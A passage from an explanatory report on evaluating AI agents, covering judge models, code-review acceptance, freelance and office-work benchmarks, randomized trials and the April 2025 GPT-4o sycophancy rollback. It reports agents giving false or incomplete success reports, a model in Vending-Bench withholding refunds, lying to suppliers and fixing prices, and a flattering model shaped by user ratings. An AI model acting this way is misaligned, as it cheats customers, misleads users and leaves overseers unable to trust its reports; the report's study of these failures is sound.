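Logs can also explain results that are unclear from the scores alone. In some runs, Im added safeguards in which a second model checked each change before it went through. These did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the retail tasks they seemed to make matters slightly worse. In one log, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, but the order's status appeared at character 950. Developers who saw only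 the scores might have concluded that the checking model was too weak and paid for a better one.

The ThinkingBox logs suggest a different fix. According to Microsoft, the agent failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search in 77.5% of the failed runs. Only 2.5% were runs in which the agent looked things up but never attempted the change.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that this reading matters even when an agent succeeds, because people use benchmarks to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test will not recur. They are answering the objection that only results count, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. The key-value store that kept no values, for example, passed every check before a reviewer found the problem by reading its code.

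A harder objection is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators use judge models, whose weaknesses Im documented. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding one specific behaviour in a log is easier than acting as an agent. That is probably right, but their judges still needed people to check their work. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, and the researchers agreed about only 23. Careful human reviewers also differ somewhat. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the same tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were on the researchers' list.

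### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's report can also mislead by leaving something out, and an omission is harder to catch than a false claim. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from four regional files, and one of the files is missing. The agent adds up the other three and reports that the total is in the spreadsheet. Checks that the spreadsheet exists and that the agent added correctly would both pass. The manager would discover the problem only by knowing roughly what the total should be, or by finding the error message in the log.

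An agent's report is weak evidence that its action took effect, partly because the agent produces its words and its actions separately. Banerjee notes that the same agent, with the same code and instructions, may issue a refund in one run and only write that it did so in another. The report also isn't an independent check on the work, because an agent that mistakes an error message for a confirmation will proceed as if the action succeeded and tell the user that it did.

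A judge model also can't easily make up for this by reading the conversation. Im cites Advani's study of false success reports, where judges given one failed run and one successful run would have picked out the failure at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

An agent's report is more useful when it contains something a program can look up. If the agent has to give a booking reference along with "Your flight has been booked", the company can search for that reference in the airline's database before the customer sees the message.

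## Judging the work by its recipients, its earnings or later events

A program can check whether a database records a refund, but not whether a software project should adopt a piece of code or whether a client would pay for an advertisement. To judge work like this, evaluators can ask the people who would receive it, count the money it makes, or wait for later events to show whether it was right.

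### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

On SWE-bench Verified, a code change only has to pass the project's tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to accept it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed the benchmark.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged (adopted). They did not know which patches came from AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

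The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR took this as a sign of how much such decisions vary and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

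The adjustment is rough. It relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty, but even at 55% the average gap would be about 16 points. The adjustment also corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject, not for bad ones they accept. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% means that about 41% of the patches are good enough, rather than 50%.

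Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which tests rarely check. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR also found weak evidence that the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores.

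METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because maintainers worked without the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. But they did not penalize patches for lacking new tests, which made acceptance easier.

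A better study of usefulness would measure how long it takes to get from a problem report to a merged patch, including the maintainer's time. It would still miss code that fails or needs rewriting months after the merge.

### Freelance projects

Most work has no tests to pass and no maintainer to review it, so evaluators need someone to stand in for the client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplies. On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633.

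An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did. Evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they decide the client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

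In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. *RLI* reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because the best agent at the benchmark's launch had an automation rate of only 2.5%, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the highest score, 41.3%, for the model of that name, which was released in November 2026. Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety also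 allowed up to 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticized the work until that agent approved it or the money ran out.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The center set the judge's strictness to match human verdicts on older models, whose work had passed 3.3% of the time. On newer models, the judge passed far too much work.

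| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so a developer could use it to find the better of two versions, but a company could not use it to decide how much work to hand over. In one project that shows what the judge can miss, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture that it had made separately in an image generator. An evaluator would have to open the model in the right software to discover this, and AI judges still don't do that reliably.

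The benchmark also reports "dollars earned", which is the price of the human's work on every project the agent completes. Nobody paid the agent, so this is an estimate of the work's value. A related measure, "autoflation", estimates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes when a client can choose between the human and the agents:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful option for each project / total cost using humans only)

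This formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects an agent would complete. The Center for AI Safety capped spending for Fable 5 at $150 a project. If the agent always used the full amount and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, a client who always tried it first would spend $150 to save an average of $100 (15.8% of $633). At an automation rate of 41.3%, the same $150 would save $261. The client would also have to pay someone to check every result.

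Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimization, where a client pays for a website to rank higher in search results. This was reasonable because a benchmark has to be scored soon after the agent stops, but it limits the index to work that someone can judge on delivery.

### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, uses tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

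In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% on GDPval and GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 74%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) compares several models' outputs on sample tasks to examine what the 70.9% means. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the benchmark is less useful for comparing the newest models.

GPT-5.2 had an automation rate of only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. This is compatible with the GDPval result because the two benchmarks test very different work. GDPval consists largely of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and administration, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and often require an agent to operate design or video software. The standards also differ, because an expert can prefer one of two reports even if a client would reject both.

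Neat formatting may also sway the experts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests. The article reports that Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professionals in 48% of tasks that called for PowerPoint slides and 46% of those that called for PDFs, and that models did worse on plain text. But the models may also be better at the kinds of work that call for slides than at the kinds that call for plain text.

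In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do. Epoch, which wanted the work done, marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

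In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report with that mistake could meet most of the requirements and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% therefore leaves out the task on which AI did best. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the employee standard.

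### Requests with many good answers

A request for a backpack under $75 has no single right answer, because several products would satisfy it and prices may change within a week. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 requests of this kind, with criteria for success instead of fixed answers. A program checks details such as arithmetic and file formats. An AI model, GPT-5.4, then compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites and scores each part of the work from 1 to 5. To pass, the work needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3.

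Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of model, software and settings, the pass rate was 32.3%.

Huang and colleagues checked the judge against two people who scored 72 parts of the agents' work. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the people and 0.64 between the two people. The judge therefore agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with each other, although neither figure is high.

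Some of the failures involved needs the user had not mentioned. In one task, a user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allowed such rentals. If they didn't, the user would lose money however good the market analysis was.

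Huang and colleagues also measured how quickly good answers go out of date. They had the judge rescore the same finished work after a delay, using the web pages as they were by then. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. When agents did the tasks afresh a month later, their scores did not systematically fall, so the tasks had not become harder. Some of the decline may be harmless to users, for example if a page went offline but the claim is still true. But a user who waits a month before acting on a recommendation may find that the price has risen or the flat is no longer available.

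These evaluations differ in how close the judge is to the person who would use the work, but all of them stop at delivery.

| Evaluation | Who judges | Standard | An effect nobody observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study | Maintainers of the project | They would merge the patch | The patch causes a fault after release |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators in place of the client | A reasonable client would accept it | The advertisement attracts customers |
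| GDPval | Experts | At least as good as a professional's work | A decision based on the report turns out well |
| Epoch's test | The organization that needs the work | Good enough for an employee | Readers learn something from the article |
| EverydayBench | An AI model | It meets written criteria | The user buys the backpack and likes it |

### Profit and how the agent makes it

Evaluators can also avoid relying on opinions by having the agent run a business and measuring how much money it makes. Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and answers complaints. In the second version, the score is the money the agent has after a simulated year.

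In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model, partly by dishonest means. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version of the test with several competing agents, it organized a price-fixing agreement.

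Withholding refunds and fixing prices both raise an agent's score when it is judged by profit. An unpaid refund increases the agent's balance by exactly what the customer loses, and a price-fixing agreement moves money from customers to the sellers. A real business might lose customers or face prosecution for this, but perhaps not within a year. Evaluators can report guardrail metrics, such as the number of unpaid refunds and false statements, next to the profit.

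Some developers see little wrong with such conduct, arguing that companies behave this way every day, that the operator should set the ethical limits, and that a writer might want a model to play a corrupt shopkeeper. That is a reasonable defence of a model in a game, but a company choosing an agent to run its shop needs to know whether the profit came from good prices or from cheating customers. The company also can't assume that the agent would behave the same way in a real shop, because a model that recognizes a simulation may give less weight to the harm it causes there.

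In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop that sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. The shop lost money in the first phase, in 2025. Claude gave discounts to people who asked for them, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person. In the second phase, newer models with better tools largely stopped the losses.

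The losses were real, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models, because the tools and procedures changed at the same time. The customers were also unusual, since many worked on AI and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. Anthropic would have needed a similar shop run by the old model or a human manager to separate these influences.

### Why one run proves little

An agent makes thousands of decisions in a simulated year, but the year is still only one result because the decisions affect each other. An agent that happens to find a cheap supplier in the first week has lower costs for the rest of the year, while one that loses its first delivery may never have enough cash to recover.

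Suppose one agent earns an average of $5,500 a year and another earns $5,000, each with a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs. If an evaluator runs each agent once, the worse one will earn more about 43% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 250 runs of each. A developer can do that many in a simulation, at some expense, but not in an office shop.

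Even comparisons between settings of the same model need repeated runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally said that the model did best on Vending-Bench at its maximum effort setting, and a correction two days later changed this to "high", a lower setting. More thinking may not help the model run a vending business, but random variation between runs could also explain why a lower setting scored best.

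Financial trading is noisier still. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and its yearly results relative to the market have a standard deviation of 20 points. It would need to trade for about 61 years before its expected advantage matched the 95% margin of error. Making thousands of trades does not solve the problem if most of them are bets on the same few companies, because one piece of news can make them all win or lose together.

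Luck is even easier to mistake for skill on a leaderboard. If 20 agents with no skill trade independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do well enough to pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The developer of a passing agent is also the most likely to publicize the result. The evaluator should therefore decide before trading starts which agents to test and for how long, and report the results for all of them.

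### Forecasts

Evaluators can also score work against later events, without relying on anyone's opinion. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from AI models and people for events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others ask how regularly published data will change. The evaluators score the forecasts once the answers are known. Those answers can't be in the models' training data, as they might be for questions about past events, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

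A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe. Exaggerating their confidence improves their score a little when they are right but worsens it more when they are wrong.

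A single event can't show whether a probability forecast was good. Suppose several unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The second forecaster is less accurate but gets the better score whenever an event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, and it takes about 320 questions for the 95% margin of error to shrink to that size.

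The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Fifty questions about the same election provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated questions, because a surprise in the national vote would decide many of them at once.

A model could score very well by copying the current odds from a prediction market, so a good score alone doesn't show that it knows anything others don't. Evaluators need to compare its forecasts with the market's at the same moment. A model that only forecasts is easier to evaluate than an agent that runs a shop, because it doesn't affect the events and evaluators don't have to work out what would have happened without it.

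A developer who asks a model to predict events a year away may have replaced it twice before the outcomes are known. Short-term questions give faster results, but a model that predicts next week's share prices well may be no better than others at predicting next year's election.

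## Running a randomized comparison of a deployed agent

To measure what its agent adds, the invented company will randomly assign customers to the agent or to its support team and compare the two groups' results. Random assignment spreads easy problems, patient customers and other unrecorded differences roughly evenly between the groups. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is the likely cause. Trials in medicine, education and hiring rely on the same reasoning, as do software companies' A/B tests.

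### The procedure

1. Choose what to randomize. If the company randomized conversations, a customer who came back might get the agent once and an employee the next time, and nobody could tell which of them had settled the problem. The company should assign each customer once and keep to that assignment throughout the test.
2. Fix the main outcome and the guardrail metrics in writing. The company's 30-day definition of a settled problem already supplies both.
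3. Calculate how many customers the test needs.
4. Check the assignment. Before the test, the company can give both groups the same service, which is known as an A/A test. A significant difference at this stage often points to a fault in the assignment or the records. During the test, the company should compare the sizes of the groups. If it meant to split customers equally, 26,000 against 25,200 looks harmless, but chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 tests. Perhaps one version loads slowly, and some customers leave before the software records them.
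5. Wait until the last customer's 30 days are over. A manager who checks the main outcome ten times along the way, and stops at the first significant result, raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. The company does need to check the guardrails early, so that it can stop a harmful agent, but it should use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks. If the outcome arrives only after the test has to end, the company can at best estimate it from earlier signs.
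6. Compare everyone the company assigned to the agent with everyone it assigned to the support team, whether or not they used what it offered them. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect.

### How many customers a test needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a common approximation is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of customers in each group, p is the usual rate of the outcome, and d is the smallest difference the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 reflects two conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.

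Suppose 20% of customers contact the company again about the same problem, and the company wants to know whether a new agent lowers this to 19%. Then p is 0.20, d is 0.01, and each group needs about 25,600 customers. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many customers.

The company's earlier comparison, 70% settled against 66%, needed about 2,200 customers in each group to reliably detect a real advantage of four percentage points. With only 1,000 in each group, it had roughly an even chance of missing it.

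Guardrails can need larger samples than the main outcome. If the support team makes mistaken refunds in 1% of cases, detecting a rise to 1.2% takes about 39,600 customers per group. A small test that finds no significant increase in mistaken refunds is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. It's better to ask whether the test can rule out an increase above the agreed limit.

The required sample is much larger when few people use the agent. Suppose the agent lowers repeat contacts by one percentage point among the customers who use it, but only 10% of those assigned to it do. The effect across the whole group is then 0.1 points, so the sample has to be a hundred times as large, about 2.56 million per group. The company can avoid much of this increase by randomizing later, for example when a customer opens the chat window, provided that both groups reach that moment in the same way.

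### Why people who never used the agent still count

Comparing customers who used the agent with those who didn't can bias the results, because customers choose whether to use it, and those with simple problems may be more willing.

A company offers 1,000 customers a hypothetical agent that has no effect. Half the customers have easy problems and half have hard ones. However the company handles them, 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones get settled. 400 customers with easy problems and 100 with hard ones choose to use the agent.

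| Customers | Settled |
|---|---|
| Used the agent | 82% (410 of 500) |
| Did not use it | 58% (290 of 500) |
| Everyone offered the agent | 70% (700 of 1,000) |
| Comparison group without the agent | 70% (700 of 1,000) |

The first two rows suggest an advantage of 24 points for an agent that does nothing, while the last two correctly show no difference.

The company can also estimate the effect on people who used the agent by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who used it. If 10% used it, an effect of 0.1 points becomes one point per user. This assumes that the offer alone changes nothing for the people who ignore it. The margin of error also grows tenfold, so dividing doesn't make up for a test that was too small.

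### Interference and novelty

An A/B test normally assumes that what happens to one customer does not depend on which version another customer gets. This assumption can fail when both groups share a support team. If the agent handles its cases well, employees have fewer calls and can serve the comparison group faster than they could without the agent, so the company underestimates the agent's benefit. If the agent passes many angry customers to the same employees, the comparison group waits longer, and the agent looks better than it is.

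The company could instead randomize whole branches, each with its own staff. But customers of the same branch tend to have similar results, so each additional customer adds less information. With 500 customers per branch and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the company would need about six times as many customers.

Novelty can distort results too. People may try a new agent out of curiosity and stop after a week, or distrust it at first and come to like it. Evaluators look for this by calculating the effect separately for each week of the test. A benefit that shrinks after the first two weeks suggests a novelty effect, but only a longer test can show this.

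### Sales per visitor and per user

An agent's measured effect also depends on which people the evaluator counts, as tests of sales assistants show. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven randomized experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. One of them covered 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. The retailer connected two-thirds of them to an AI chatbot and sent the rest its usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

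Shoppers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more. The study's standard error implies a 95% interval from about 5% to 28%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain even with 44,614 people. The gain also applies only to shoppers who had a question. It averaged 27 cents per shopper in that group, so if 2% of all visitors ask questions, the gain is about half a cent per visitor.

The result also depends on what the agent is compared with, because a chatbot should easily beat a message that nobody is available. In further tests, Fang and colleagues found the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers spent 11.5% more with a chatbot that could pass them to a person than with human agents alone, but the evidence for this was weaker.

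Another experiment tested AI-written marketing messages on 13.7 million people. As a precaution, the retailer sent AI-written messages to only about 40% of the people in the AI group. Sales across the whole AI group were 1.6% higher than in the comparison group, which is the intention-to-treat effect. If the retailer chose the recipients at random, dividing by 40% gives an effect of 4% among them. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of about −5% to +8% for the whole group and about −12% to +20% for the recipients.

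A sample of 13.7 million was too small because hardly anyone buys after a marketing message and a few buyers spend a lot. For an amount such as spending, the formula becomes n ≈ 16σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation. By this formula, the retailer would have needed about 226 million people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size. The effect on the share of people who bought anything, a less noisy outcome, was statistically significant at 3%.

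Fang and colleagues also checked whether AI had persuaded people to buy things they regretted. They tracked returns for a year and found no increase in any of the four experiments with such data. This is reassuring but less reliable than the sales results, because only buyers can return something and the AI had changed who bought. Randomization therefore doesn't guarantee that the two groups of buyers are alike.

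Interference was probably small, because buyers in the AI groups made up less than 3% of the retailer's active shoppers. For the same reason, the experiments can't show what happens once everyone has the AI and sellers compete for the same customers. Three of the seven experiments ran for less than two weeks, and the analysis of the messaging experiment covered only the first day of about a month, so those four provide little evidence about whether the effects fade as the novelty wears off.

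A vendor's trial of its own product provides the per-visitor figure that the chatbot experiment lacks. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent made by the company Tannenbaum founded and runs. Many of the 100 participating websites came through Tannenbaum's business contacts, and no independent statistician reviewed the analysis. From May to September 2026, visitors got no agent, Javo, or an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and safeguards. Twenty of the sites also offered some visitors a chat with an employee.

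Tannenbaum reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%), although only about 8% of visitors wrote to it. Dividing the increase by that 8% gives 124% per user, a figure Tannenbaum includes but warns against treating as a causal effect. People who write to a sales agent are often already close to buying. If they would have provided 30% of revenue without the agent, a 10% rise in total revenue means that their spending rose by a third.

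Comparing only the people who used the agent can be fair if both groups see exactly the same thing until they decide whether to use it. Visitors to the Javo and GPT-5.2 versions saw the same greeting, and neither model had written anything before the visitor's first message. Almost equal shares of visitors sent a message, 8.07% and 8.06%. Among those who did, the share who bought, booked or left their details was 21.6% higher with Javo.

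However, the reported results don't fit together well. The two agents should have received equal numbers of visitors, but the engagement figures imply about 5.6 million for Javo and 5.7 million for GPT-5.2. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10,000. Tannenbaum also reports that revenue across all visitors was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. If the 21.6% advantage among the 8% who wrote to an agent were the only cause, they would have to provide 78% of all revenue. In the trial plan, they account for about 29% of purchases, bookings and enquiries. Larger orders could explain some of this difference. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the trial is more useful as an example of design than as evidence that Javo increases sales.

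### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test can also favour a version that is worse for users if the test's metrics leave out the harm. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o was mainly a chatbot model, but companies test agents in the same way.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

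Before launch, the model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and then in A/B tests with a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

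People who talked to HH before launch were less happy with it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off because it tried too often to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

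The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

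The A/B tests tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. These metrics show whether users liked an answer and came back, but not whether the answer was true or what happened when they acted on it. A user may give a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job, then regret following it a month later. The tests did not measure sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it.

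The ratings were not an independent check either, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. Good ratings in the test may have shown mainly that the training had worked.

Average results can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the sample-size formula, an A/B test would need about 2.3 million people per group to detect a 10% relative increase in a problem that rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, the cases don't establish how many of these crises ChatGPT caused. HH was also in general use for only a few days.

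The test's baseline was another limitation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to. An A/B test against GG could therefore show at most that HH was worse than a model that already flattered users.

### How OpenAI's launch tests have changed

In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some models, an early trial with volunteers.

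The sycophancy tests were in place for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This kind of check needs no extra users and could have caught the problem in April. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests used a similar score, they share a weakness with the thumbs-up ratings.

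OpenAI has been less specific about long-term outcomes. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't explain how. It still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are hard to interpret, because people may come back to something that helps them or to something they depend on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

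That month, OpenAI also expanded its standard safety tests for new models to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide risk. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing an unreleased model on recent conversations with an older one. OpenAI removes the old model's answer, has the new model write one, and counts how often undesirable behaviour occurs. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of such behaviour and later compared them with real use. Across several GPT-5 models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although a few were much further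 off.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, since the new model might delete a file or send a message. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original project files and earlier tool responses, another model could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones.

A replay exposes no users to the new model and can cover far more conversations than a tester could read. But it can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it tests only the model's next response. It would probably have detected HH's flattery if OpenAI had been looking for it, but it would not have shown whether users made worse decisions over the following month.

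### METR's developers who would not work without AI

METR, which also ran the study of maintainers' decisions, needed software developers to agree to do some of their work without AI, and many were no longer willing. Experiments on online shoppers and ChatGPT users don't require this kind of agreement.

In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That result applies only to the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026.

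The second experiment began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task before METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for it. They then recorded how long the task took.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
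| 47 new ones | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR was more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

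A few missing tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, or by 45%. If the developer withholds the last task, the experiment finds no effect, even though METR assigned the other ten at random.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. This made the two groups of tasks less comparable, even though they had been assigned at random. Time was hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers refuse to take part.

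METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how large. It is considering six other approaches, each with its own weaknesses.

| Approach | Why it might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More developers may accept a brief period without AI | They may save some tasks for afterwards |
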